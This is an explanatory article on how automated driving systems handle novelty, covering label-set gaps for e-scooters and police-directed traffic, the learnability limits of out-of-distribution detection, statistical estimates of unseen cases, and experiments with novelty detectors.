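# Novelty in automated driving: unfamiliar vehicles and traffic directed by police

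## What counts as new to an automated driving system

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver, within set limits. Driverless taxis use such systems. Developers build much of an ADS from examples. They record traffic, have people label what the recordings show, and fit statistical models to the result. Even a very large collection of examples leaves out some things that an ADS will meet on the road. Some of these are vehicles, such as the first electric scooters or a trailer of an unusual shape. Others are actions, such as a police officer standing in a junction and waving cars through a red light. Human drivers mostly cope with both. How well an ADS copes depends largely on whether its examples included anything similar, so "new" has a more technical meaning here than in ordinary speech.

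### The parts of the system and the data behind them

*Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang, 2021) describes a common architecture with three parts: one perceives the surroundings and the vehicle's own state, one interprets the situation and decides on an action, and one plans the path and controls the vehicle. Engineers often divide the same work into perception, prediction and planning instead. Perception turns the signals of cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a list of objects, each with a position, size, speed and category. Prediction extends each object's path a few seconds ahead. Planning chooses a path and speed for the vehicle that avoid the predicted paths and follow the traffic rules. A mistake in one stage passes to the stages after it. Some newer designs replace these stages with a single "end-to-end"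 network that turns sensor signals into driving commands. According to *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of rare things in driving images, such models have made automated driving even more dependent on its training data.

Development data are all the data developers use to train, tune and test an AI component before release. The public research dataset nuScenes illustrates such data. *nuScenes Revisited* (2025) describes its 1,000 selected driving scenes from two cities, with three-dimensional boxes around objects of 23 classes. Developers can test a component by replaying recordings like these. They can also run a closed-loop test, in a simulator or on a road, in which the system's actions change what it encounters next.

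The categories come from a label set, the fixed list that a perception model can choose from. People choose what goes on this list, partly for convenience. The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020) describes reducing the dataset's 23 annotated classes to 10 for its object-detection task by merging similar classes and removing those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers all became "pedestrian". Ambulances, police vehicles and "personal mobility", the class for people on scooters and similar devices, became "void", which excluded them from the task. A model trained for the ten-class task therefore has no output that distinguishes a police officer from a passer-by, although the annotators had recorded the difference. This is a research benchmark, and a company's own label set may be much more detailed, but any finite list involves such choices.

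Developers also define an operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, times and traffic conditions in which an ADS is designed to work. If the vehicle cannot continue safely, the ADS brings it to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. It may also request remote assistance, which is advice or confirmation from a person elsewhere while the ADS keeps control of the driving. The conditions in the ODD do not always match those in the developer's data. A developer may hold thousands of hours of snow recordings and still exclude snow from the ODD. A city street on a dry afternoon can be well inside the ODD and contain a vehicle that appears nowhere in the data. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, consider it impossible to validate a complete ODD because sensor data can vary in too many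 ways.

### New relative to which data

An object, behaviour or rule encountered in service is new to an ADS if the system's development data contained no examples of it, or too few to learn from. Because novelty depends on this data, the same scene can be new to one ADS and routine for another.

Ordinary motorway traffic can be new to a driving system that trained only on other roads. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests of a model trained only on urban streets, intersections and roundabouts, for which traffic at up to 90 km/h counted as outside the training distribution. The model works from a top-down image in which pixel values encode speed. At motorway speeds, those values, the braking distances and the steering response all fell outside the range covered in training. The image also extended only 96 metres ahead, a gap that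 two vehicles approaching each other at 90 km/h each close in about 1.9 seconds.

Whether an e-scooter counts as new also depends on the label set. A model with the ten nuScenes classes has no category for a person riding one. *Mixed Signals* (2025), another driving dataset, has a class for "portable personal mobility vehicles" that covers electric scooters, hoverboards and segways. *MicroVision* (Rasch and Pai, 2026), a dataset recorded in Gothenburg over a full year, separates the e-scooterist (rider and vehicle together) from the parked e-scooter. But it leaves out mopeds and large cargo cycles because they appeared too rarely and would have unbalanced the data, so a dataset that fills one gap in the labels can still omit other rare vehicles.

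There is no agreed minimum number of training examples for a class. nuScenes dropped classes with fewer than 10,000 annotations, whereas Rasch and Pai trained detectors on a class with 5,091 e-scooterists. The number needed presumably depends on how varied the object is and on what the model learned from related objects, so a count of examples is at best a rough guide.

What counts as new also changes over time. Greer and Trivedi (2024), in *Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification*, describe a data-collection car that passes the same intersection repeatedly until the intersection is no longer novel and further visits teach a model little. They measure novelty by how much a whole scene differs from the data already labelled, so familiar objects can form an unfamiliar situation. One of their examples of an unexpected situation is a police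 officer who needs the driver's attention. Developers can also reduce what is new to a system after release by adding examples and updating the software. In the United States, such an update is a software recall when it remedies a safety defect that the company has filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

### Four kinds of novelty

An object can fall outside the label set, and the standard example is the e-scooter before it had a label. A perception model must still output something for such an object, and the output depends on the categories available. The *Waymo Open Dataset* page in the documentation for the software library py123d lists five box labels for that dataset: unknown, vehicle, pedestrian, sign and cyclist. With so few labels, almost any road user plausibly fits one of them, but "vehicle" then covers a wide range of sizes and movements. A catch-all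 such as "unknown" helps only if the model assigns it, and a model can place a strange object in a familiar class with high confidence.

A known object can also appear in a new configuration. Any reasonable label set has a category for pickup trucks, but the training data may not include one being towed backwards. The system can then label the truck correctly and still mispredict its path, because a predictor trained only on trucks driving forwards will tend to extend the path in the direction the bonnet faces.

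In other cases, the objects and their arrangement are familiar but the behaviour is not. For example, cars cross on red because an officer waves them on. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow or stop the traffic behind them in all lanes of a freeway, and drivers who would normally overtake stay back. The perception system may locate and classify every object correctly, but the prediction model can still be wrong because it has learned to associate red lights with cars stopping.

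The last kind of novelty concerns the rule that the ADS itself must follow. Under manual traffic control, traffic is directed by a police officer or other authorised person, whose signals override lights and signs. The ADS must then predict that other cars will cross on red and also work out whether it may cross itself, or must stop on green. Other drivers' behaviour and the rule for the ADS usually change together at such a junction, but an ADS can handle one change and fail at the other, for example by correctly predicting the cross traffic but still obeying a light that no longer applies.

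Whether the rule has "changed" for the planner depends on what input it receives. The law that puts the officer above the light was in force all along. If the input includes the officer and the gesture, this is a rare case under a fixed rule, and more examples should help. But if perception passes on only "red light" and "pedestrian near the junction", as it would with a ten-class label set, the same input sometimes calls for stopping and sometimes for going, and more examples in that form cannot separate the two. Rausch and colleagues make a related point with two nearly identical photographs of pedestrians by a zebra crossing. The vehicle has to stop in one and may drive on in the other, so a difference of a few pixels can matter more than a complete change of scenery.

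### What did not exist and what nobody sampled

Some things are missing from the development data because they did not exist when developers collected it. E-scooters are a recent arrival on public roads, and a company that finished collecting before they appeared could not have recorded one by driving more. Other things existed, but the recording cars rarely or never encountered them. One example is police officers directing traffic, a practice older than the electric traffic light. Developers can fill this second kind of gap before release by driving more or by searching existing recordings better. For vehicles that nobody has built yet, they have to rely on what the ADS does when it first encounters one.

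A driving dataset can contain few examples of some kinds of people on the road. The *data card nuScenes* lists 208,240 boxes around adult pedestrians, 727 around police officers and 395 around people on personal mobility devices. There are fewer distinct officers than boxes, because annotators box the same person again in each annotated frame, and the officers in view are not necessarily directing traffic.

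In a broader study, Embacher and colleagues had annotators spend eight months going through 423,798 images from eleven established driving datasets and marking 90 rare classes, including police officers, police motorcycles and city scooters. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, or less than one image in about 1,380. A class counts as rare if it seldom appears in driving recordings, even if, like pets, it is common in daily life.

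Their work also exposes a gap that lies between the two already described. KITTI, one of the eleven datasets, came with 8 labelled classes, yet the annotators found 47 of the 90 rare classes in its images. BDD100K came with 12 labelled classes and contained 80 of the rare ones. The cameras had captured these objects, but nobody had labelled them. For a model trained on the original labels, such an object is part of the background or of some broader class, and can be as new in practice as one that no camera recorded. This kind of gap is the easiest to close, provided someone knows what to search for.

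### Distribution shift, anomaly and corner case

Several terms overlap with novelty, and authors use them inconsistently. Distribution shift means that the inputs a system receives in service, taken as a whole, differ statistically from the development data. A wet November can cause such a shift without presenting the system with anything new. If one oddly loaded truck appears in a year of driving, it is new but does not noticeably change the statistics. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to flag individual inputs that are unlike the development data.

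Ferreira and colleagues use "novelty" only for inputs outside the predefined categories, such as a dog crossing the road when the model has no label for dogs. They use "semantic shift" for a known category with an unfamiliar appearance, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter clothes when the detector was trained in summer. Rausch and colleagues define novel data more broadly, as data that differ in some respect from the training data, which covers both cases. Ferreira and colleagues also warn that unfamiliar data are not always dangerous and that familiar data can be, which applies under either definition. For example, a model can misread an ordinary pedestrian on an ordinary street.

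An anomaly is a departure from expected normal behaviour. Rausch and colleagues hold that, given sufficiently diverse training data, every anomaly is a novelty, while many novelties are not anomalies. The second claim is easy to accept, since a tram is new to an ADS from a city without trams but is not abnormal. The first seems to hold only if the data define what is normal. If the traffic code defines it instead, a car that runs a red light is an anomaly even when the training data include many such cars and it is therefore not new to the system.

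"Corner case" is the loosest of these terms. Authors generally mean a rare or difficult situation, and much of the literature lists examples at several levels: faulty pixels, changes of weather or place, strange objects, odd arrangements of objects, and whole scenarios that unfold over time. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that such lists are based on what humans find difficult and not on what the dataset covers. Their best example is the traffic jam, which an earlier taxonomy counts as an anomaly, although it is the normal case for commercial systems from BMW and Daimler that drive without constant supervision, since they operate only in traffic jams.

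They propose to define corner cases by the training data instead. Let x be a sensor sample such as a camera image, y its correct label, and P the distribution of the samples and labels in the training data. A new sample is a corner case if P(x, y) ≈ 0, that is, if the training data contain practically nothing like this combination. Two types follow:

- In a semantic corner case, P(y) ≈ 0 for the label and P ≈ 0 for the affected part of the image, while P(x) > 0 for the image as a whole. An unknown object stands in an otherwise familiar street.
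- In a co-variate corner case, P(x) ≈ 0 for the whole image, while P(y) > 0. The objects are all known, but fog, darkness or a faulty sensor has altered the entire picture.

It follows that a sample stops being a corner case once developers add similar samples to the training set. This agrees with novelty as a relation and resolves the traffic-jam contradiction. Most of the old levels also fit. Faulty pixels and changes in weather become co-variate cases, and strange objects become semantic ones. A child running out from behind a parked car, the textbook corner case, may be neither, because the event is risky but the training data can already contain many examples of it.

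The definitions have limits that matter for unusual vehicles and police-directed traffic. They set no threshold for "approximately zero", and closeness to the training data is a matter of degree. In a fog experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, one image-segmentation model scored 75.8 in light fog and 68.5 in dense fog, on a 100-point measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, so there is no obvious point at which fog becomes "new". The towed pickup doesn't clearly fit the definitions either. Its label is common, so it doesn't meet the semantic formula, and the image as a whole is ordinary, so it doesn't meet the co-variate one. The three authors allow for unknown variants of known categories in their prose, but their formula is stricter. A more serious limit is that the definitions apply to one sample at a time, and the three authors leave behaviour over time to future work. Cars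 that cross on red because an officer directs them to are unusual as a sequence, but a single frame may show only some cars in a junction.

### An e-scooter under the wrong label

A gap in the label set can cause an automated driving system to mispredict where a road user will be. Rasch and Pai note that many image datasets group pedestrians and riders as "person" or omit e-scooters, and that an e-scooterist can look like a pedestrian from afar while travelling at a cyclist's speed. Suppose perception labels a rider moving at 25 km/h as a pedestrian, and the predictor assigns a typical walking speed of 5 km/h. After two seconds the rider has travelled 13.9 metres instead of the predicted 2.8, so the predicted position is about 11 metres wrong.

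If the rider is on a cycle path, 12 metres from where it crosses the vehicle's lane, reaching the crossing at walking speed would take 8.6 seconds, so a planner could treat it as clear. The rider actually gets there in 1.7 seconds, at the same time as a car that is 24 metres from the crossing and travelling at 50 km/h.

The assumed walking speed is realistic, since moving pedestrians in nuScenes average 1.3 metres per second. Moving bicycles average 4 metres per second, so labelling the rider as a cyclist would help, but a prediction at that speed would still place the rider 5.9 metres behind their actual position after two seconds.

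Real systems are partly protected from this error because perception also measures speed. A predictor that assumed the measured speed would continue would make almost no error here, whatever the label. The error reaches the full 11 metres only if the predictor uses the typical speed of the class instead of the measured speed. If it gave the two equal weight, the error would be 5.6 metres. The label matters most just after a rider emerges from behind a parked van, before the sensors have tracked the movement long enough to measure it well. It also helps predict braking distance and choice of route, which differ among pedestrians, cyclists and e-scooterists. Rasch and Pai therefore base the label on what the person is doing, so someone pushing an e-scooter is a pedestrian next to a vehicle and becomes an e-scooterist on mounting it.

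## What theory says about recognising and counting unseen cases

An ADS that mistakes an e-scooterist for a pedestrian could still drive safely by slowing down or leaving more room if it detected that the label was doubtful. Developers use OOD detection to flag such cases. Learning theory sets limits on how reliable this detection can be, and two simple statistical rules help estimate how much a developer has yet to see.

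### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

An OOD detector gives each input x a score s(x), which is higher the more familiar the input appears. The developer chooses a threshold λ, and the detector flags x as new if s(x) < λ. One kind of score estimates density, meaning how closely the development data crowd around x. Schmidt and colleagues suggest measuring the distance from x to its nearest neighbours among the training samples, for example. Another kind uses the classifier's own confidence. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, give the usual formula, in which f_k is the network's raw output for class k:

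s(x) = the largest value, over all classes k, of exp(f_k) / Σ_c exp(f_c)

If a ten-class model produces 8 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 0 for the other eight classes, the score is 0.995, which passes almost any threshold.

The detection rate is the share of new inputs that score below λ, and the false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that do. Raising λ increases both. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen new one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Researchers also report the false-alarm rate when λ is set so that the detector flags 95% of the new inputs in a test set. Others report the share of new inputs the detector accepts when λ is set so that it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. Both measures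 are called FPR95, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at any threshold a vehicle could use. Suppose the scores of familiar and new inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for an AUROC of 0.95. To catch 95% of the new inputs, the detector must also flag about 25% of the familiar ones. If the developer allows a false-alarm rate of only 1%, the detector misses half of the new inputs.

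At 10 frames a second, a vehicle processes 36,000 frames an hour, so even a 1% false-alarm rate flags about 360 familiar frames an hour as new. Suppose that one new object appears in ten hours of driving and stays in view for five seconds, or 50 frames. A detector with a 95% detection rate and the same false-alarm rate flags about 48 of those frames and about 3,600 familiar ones, so only about 1.3% of its flags are correct. With π for the share of frames that are new, D for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is πD / (πD + (1 − π)F). F would have to be about 0.003% to produce only one false flag an hour. The AUROC does not depend on π, as Fang and colleagues point out in an extended version of their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), so it does not reveal this problem.

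One odd shadow can trigger a flag in many frames in a row, so the 360 flagged frames amount to fewer than 360 separate alarms. A developer could require three consecutive flags before the vehicle reacts. This would cut false alarms to one in a million frames if errors in successive frames were independent, but successive frames are nearly identical, so the actual reduction is much smaller. Requiring three flags also delays the vehicle's reaction, which matters when a rider has just emerged from behind a van.

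### Familiar pixels with a new meaning

People raise an arm to hail a taxi, greet a friend or shade their eyes, so a density score for an image x of someone in ordinary clothes doing so is high. The score remains high when the raised arm is a command to stop, because it depends only on how common x is, even though the correct response has changed. A confidence score has the same problem. In the ten-class example, 0.995 for "pedestrian" is correct because the person is a pedestrian. The label set has no competing category for "person giving a command".

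More context can help because a uniform, white gloves and a position in the middle of the junction make the whole image less common, and a detector that considers the combination might flag it. Schmidt and colleagues note that a model sensitive to location treats a known object in an unusual place like an unknown object, while a model that ignores location doesn't register anything unusual.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, gives a similar example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car stops, lets the person cross if they want to, and drives on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good dataset contains people, poles and stop signs, but the essential difference between these scenes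 is whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar data. This is closer to what matters for safety, but a developer who checks only the perception output would still miss the problem of the police officer's raised arm. "Pedestrian" is a correct prediction for the officer, and the mistake appears only when the planner doesn't act on the command.

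### When OOD detection is provably not learnable

Fang and colleagues asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect novelty from familiar examples alone. Let R_in be the risk of error on familiar inputs, R_out the risk of accepting new ones, and α the share of inputs that are new. The overall risk is then (1 − α)R_in + αR_out. They call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection learnable for a given set of possible worlds if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable risk in every world. The same guaranteed rate of improvement must hold in all of them.

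If every possible world is allowed, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is not learnable for any non-trivial family of detectors, because familiar and new inputs can overlap. In the extreme case, the two look exactly alike. If a share α of inputs is new, a detector that flags nothing then has risk α, and one that flags everything has risk 1 − α. Which detector is better depends on α, and familiar examples contain no information about it.

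Fang and colleagues turn this into a necessary condition. The lowest overall risk must equal (1 − α) times the lowest possible R_in plus α times the lowest possible R_out. With complete overlap, flagging nothing brings R_in to zero and flagging everything brings R_out to zero, so the condition requires an overall risk of zero. The condition fails because the lowest risk a single detector can achieve is the smaller of α and 1 − α. A planner faces complete overlap if it receives only "pedestrian near the junction" for both an officer and a passer-by. The theorem for common neural-network detectors covers only a single familiar class, and Fang and colleagues suspect that there are exceptions with several classes.

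Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is learnable for standard fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10^24,082 possible versions, so the guarantee has little practical value. In their 2024 paper, they prove similar impossibility results with AUROC as the criterion, so the difficulty doesn't come from a bad choice of threshold.

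Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar cases do not overlap, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many familiar distributions. This holds even with no limits on the family of detectors and no common bound across worlds on the number of examples needed. The result disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

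The positive results need a gap between familiar and new inputs, or some regularity in how the inputs are distributed. Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure succeeds if every new input lies more than a distance τ from all familiar ones. It accepts an input only if no novelty allowed by the assumptions could have produced it, which here means accepting any input within τ of a training example. If the familiar inputs also fit within a region of known maximum size, a developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Without a gap, detection is still learnable if the probability density of either the familiar or the new inputs varies smoothly enough.

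Fang and colleagues similarly distinguish "far" novelty, which is learnable under suitable conditions, from "near" novelty, which may not be. A jet fighter taxiing across the road is presumably far from ordinary traffic, while an e-scooterist who resembles a pedestrian at a distance is near. A developer cannot check whether there is a gap between ordinary traffic and a vehicle that nobody has built yet.

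These worst-case theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every world in a broad set, but they don't imply that a particular detector will miss a particular vehicle. They also assume that the detector has no new examples to learn from, whereas a developer can add a few e-scooters to the training set. Garov and Chaudhuri think that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. Experiments are needed to measure how well detectors work on unfamiliar vehicles.

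### A formal theory of novelty

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, separate novelty in the world from novelty in what a system observes, and both from the system's own verdict. A state of the world w is a world novelty if it differs by more than a threshold δ from everything the system has experienced:

min D(w′, w) > δ, over all earlier states w′

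D is a task-dependent measure of dissimilarity. Observation novelty has the same form, except that D compares the states after sensors and processing have reduced them to observations. Agent novelty occurs when the system itself classifies the input as new or fails to match it to any state it has.

A world novelty that produces no observation novelty is called imperceptible. An officer's wave is imperceptible to a planner that receives only "red light" and "pedestrian", so a better detector inside the planner would not help. If the planner's input includes the gesture but the system treats it as routine, the novelty is ignored, and a better detector could help. In faux novelty, a transmission glitch makes a familiar scene look new. On the road, this would be one source of false alarms.

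Boult and colleagues add a measure of regret, which is the system's loss minus the loss it would have incurred with the best action. A novelty is managed when regret is small. They illustrate this with a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. A controller designed for normal gravity did just as well when they changed the gravity or the pole's length within reasonable limits, but did worse when a constant sideways force acted on the cart. Similarly, an ADS that mislabels an e-scooterist but tracks the rider's speed and leaves enough room has managed the novelty without recognising it.

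The framework doesn't provide a detector. Only an observer with access to the full state of the world could compute world novelty, and the answer depends on the chosen D and δ. Boult and colleagues do use the framework to predict more difficulty where something is new in the world but not in the observations, or the reverse, and where a scene could have many labels but the one that matters refers to something physically small. An officer's hand in a camera view of a whole junction seems to fit both descriptions.

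### Estimating the chance of an unseen type

A developer can estimate how often something new will turn up without knowing what it will be. Suppose the developer has sorted a fleet's 10,000 logged unusual encounters by type, and 150 types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, divides the number of types seen once by the total number of observations. Here it gives 150 / 10,000, a 1.5% chance that the next unusual encounter is of an unseen type. If the fleet has one unusual encounter every 100 miles, it will meet an unseen type about once every 6,700 miles.

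The estimate can be justified by removing each encounter from the log in turn and checking whether its type still appears among the other 9,999. The type is missing only for the 150 singletons. If type i has probability p_i, the expected chance of an unseen type after N observations is Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^N. The expected value of the estimate is Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^(N−1), which is almost the same for rare types.

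The estimate depends on how finely people sort the log. Treating "pickup towed backwards" and "van towed backwards" as separate types, rather than counting both as "vehicle under tow", produces more singletons and raises the estimate. A sensible rule is to give two encounters the same type if the ADS should handle them the same way. The log must also be complete. If it contains only encounters that the ADS flagged, it omits the imperceptible and ignored novelties, and the estimate can be far too low. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so a 1.5% chance of something new could mean harmless parade floats or officers directing traffic.

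### What a run without errors proves

The rule of three applies when a system has made no errors. If the error rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without error is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence. An ADS that has passed 1,000 officer-controlled intersections without error could therefore have an error rate as high as 0.3%. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, it would have to pass 30,000 without error. A single error in the first 1,000 would raise the limit to about 0.47%.

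Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, recommends testing for 3 to 10 times the distance expected between mishaps. The lower multiple matches the rule of three. If one critical mishap is expected per 100 million miles, the upper multiple requires a billion miles of testing, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Such calculations predate automated cars, and Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points to aerospace examples by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini.

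Both rules assume independent observations from a fixed distribution, and the rule of three also assumes that the system under test does not change. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) object that some failures are neither random nor independent. Suppose the 1,000 passes came from 50 junctions, with 20 passes at each, and success depended entirely on the junction. The fleet would then have 50 independent observations instead of 1,000, and the limit would be about 6%.

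Change over time is a bigger problem. In a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, also titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman warned that every software update or change in the operating environment could invalidate earlier experience. If a developer updated the software after 600 of the 1,000 intersections and can't show that the update didn't change the relevant behaviour, only the last 400 count, and the limit rises to 0.75%.

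The Good–Turing estimate covers types that the fleet happened not to meet, but not types that first reached the road after logging ended, even if the log contains few singletons. Operators can restrict the estimate to recent months, but having fewer observations makes it less precise.

### The heavy-tail argument

Koopman argues that repeatedly driving a vehicle, finding failures and fixing them may never make it safe enough. His 2018 slides compare two imaginary fleets, each of which meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and drives a billion miles in testing. The first fleet faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Testing reveals each kind about ten times, and with luck the developer fixes them all. The second fleet faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Testing reveals about 1% of them, and fixing those increases the distance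 between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million. The second distribution has a heavy tail, in which each event is very rare but together the events make up much of the risk.

The Good–Turing estimate can help tell the two fleets apart. In the second fleet's log of about 1,000 surprises, about 990 would be singletons, which implies a 99% chance that the next surprise is of an unseen kind. The first fleet's log would contain almost no singletons. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide, and a company with good records could use them to examine the shape of the tail.

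One reply is that surprises come in families. Suppose the 100,000 kinds form 2,000 families of 50, and one example is enough to fix a whole family. A billion miles of testing would then reveal about 39% of the families, and the distance between surprises would grow to about 1.65 million miles. With only 100 families, the second fleet would do as well as the first. Koopman partly accepts this in the abstract of *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), where he grants that generalising from observed data to classes of unusual situations will help. So the disagreement is largely about how far a fix generalises. Training on one oddly towed pickup may well help with others, but it is hard to see how it would help with a police officer's gestures.

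Simulation can also produce rare events faster than driving can. O'Kelly et al. (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*, sampled dangerous highway situations more often and corrected for this in the estimate, which made the evaluation 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random simulation. But the method needs a model of how often each kind of traffic behaviour occurs. It can find rare combinations within that model but cannot add behaviour the model leaves out. In his slides, Koopman makes the same objection to simulation in general, that it tests only what someone has thought of.

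Developers can also learn from near misses. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Koopman, Kane and Black describe an approach in which a company monitors unusual situations closely and fixes each problem before a similar one causes harm. They recognise that the approach can fail if many vehicles meet the same unhandled case at once.

In his more recent article, Koopman argues that a developer doesn't have to catch every rare case, only enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable, and that remote assistance can cover many of the rest. He thinks current robotaxis need it to be viable outside very restricted conditions. But remote assistance works only if the vehicle sends a request, and machine-learning models tend to be overconfident in the cases they have not learned. The vehicle therefore still needs a detector for unfamiliar cases, with all the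 limits described above. Staffing is also a constraint, because a power cut that disables a city's traffic lights can make a large part of the fleet request help at once.

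## Experiments on detecting unfamiliar vehicles

The theorems do not establish how well a detector works on a particular vehicle. Researchers measure this by putting strange objects into road scenes, or by withholding a class such as construction vehicles from training and testing whether the detector notices it. *Detecting What Matters* (2025), a study of three-dimensional object detection, describes two failures, in which a perception model misses an unknown object or reports a familiar category with too much confidence.

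### Confidence and uncertainty scores

The method that needs the least computation uses the perception model's own output. In segmentation, the model assigns a class to every camera pixel or lidar point, and the detector computes a score for each one. Common scores use the highest class probability, the raw class outputs, or the entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many classes. The detector flags an excavator if the model splits probability between "truck" and "building" over most of the excavator's surface. It misses an auto-rickshaw, a three-wheeled taxi, if the vehicle looks enough like a small van for the model to classify it with high confidence.

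Neural networks are often overconfident. *Novel Scenario Detection in Road Traffic Images* (Kratz, 2019) shows a network with ten categories that classified a lamb as a bird with probability 0.995. One reason is that class probabilities must add up to one, so they only compare the classes with each other and cannot indicate that none of them fits.

Schmidt and colleagues use segmentation models that estimate this separately. For each of K classes, the model outputs an amount of support κ, and the uncertainty is

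u = K / Σκ

In the usual version, κ is 1 for a class with no support. With ten classes and no support for any of them, u is 1. If one class has κ = 91 and the others have 1, u falls to 0.1. It is also 0.1 if every class has κ = 10, although the model then gives every class the same probability. So this score detects a vehicle that resembles nothing in the training data, but can miss one that strongly resembles several classes, which entropy would detect.

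### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a small set of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Developers train it on familiar images until the rebuilt pixels closely match the originals. The detector then flags any new image that differs from its rebuilt version by more than a threshold. Rausch and colleagues describe a version with the threshold at the 99th percentile of the differences measured on the training images, which would flag about 1% of familiar images. The detector can catch a vehicle only if it is hard to rebuild from familiar parts, as a parade float might be. It could miss a cargo cycle made of ordinary wheels and flat panels.

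Earlier researchers had trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and found that it was good at flagging letters as new. Rausch and colleagues made the task harder by also withholding three of the ten digits from training. The ordinary autoencoder accepted too many of the withheld digits as familiar, because their strokes resemble those of the digits it was trained on. A redesigned version, which compares the meaning of the original and rebuilt images instead of their pixels, found all the new data in this experiment. Digits are much simpler than streets, however. Kratz tested three autoencoder-based detectors on road images with weather or landscapes that were not in the training data. Two were reliable on simulated scenes with little variety, but results were consistently worse on real images.

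A related method regenerates the scene from the model's interpretation of it and looks for regions that differ from the camera image. If the model has labelled an excavator as a building, the regenerated image shows a wall where the excavator stands, so the method can in principle catch a mistake even when the model is confident. *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019) is an early example. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) reports that most current work has moved away from reconstruction because it takes too much computation.

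### Distance in feature space

Before a network classifies an input, it turns the input into a list of numbers called features. Inputs that the network treats as similar have similar features. A detector can record the features of the training examples and flag any input whose features are far from theirs.

In *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation*, Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues (2022) train a network to tell each training image from all the others. They fit a probability distribution to the resulting features and treat a whole camera image as new if its likelihood is low. One strange vehicle in an ordinary street probably changes the features of the whole image only slightly, so the basic method suits unfamiliar surroundings better than unfamiliar vehicles. The paper also gives examples of applying the method to segments of an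 image.

Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, score individual lidar points with a method called LIDO. During training, the network builds a prototype for each class, which is an average of the features of correctly classified points, weighted by confidence. A second branch of the network learns to give familiar points long feature vectors. For a new point, the anomaly score is

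s = ½ (s_sem + s_cont)

The first term, s_sem, multiplies one minus the similarity to the nearest prototype by the entropy of the class probabilities, then rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. The second, s_cont, is max(0, 1 − ‖f‖² / r), where f is the feature vector from the second branch and r is a fixed threshold. Because s_sem is a product, a confident classification pushes it towards zero even if the point lies far from every prototype. The second term can then still raise the overall score, but only to 0.5.

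A bulldozer has a wide blade and tracks, which cars and lorries lack, so its points should lie far from the car and lorry prototypes. The points of a distant e-scooterist probably lie close to the pedestrian prototype, which would make the rider hard to detect by distance from the prototypes.

### Open-set and open-vocabulary detectors

An ordinary object detector draws boxes around objects in the categories it was trained on. An open-set detector must also find unknown objects and separate them from the background, as *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) explains. *YOLO-UniOW* (2024) does this with a "wildcard", an extra learned category for objects that match none of the named ones. To be detected as unknown, a new vehicle must be distinguishable from the background and must not look too much like a known category. A detector may therefore miss a low grey trailer against a grey wall, or mistake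 an auto-rickshaw for a car.

Open-vocabulary models compare parts of a scene with written names, so a developer can add a category by typing a word, but someone still has to think of the word. *LOSC* (2025), a study of lidar segmentation, gives one list of five names for nuScenes construction vehicles, including "bulldozer" and "crane", and a longer list of sixteen, which adds "backhoe", "trencher" and "forklift". Neither list contains "grader", a common road-building machine. The model may still match a grader to "bulldozer", because the two look alike, but it may also match it to "truck". Adding the name "e-scooter" could be much faster than labelling thousands of examples, if the underlying model learned from captioned pictures of e-scooters.

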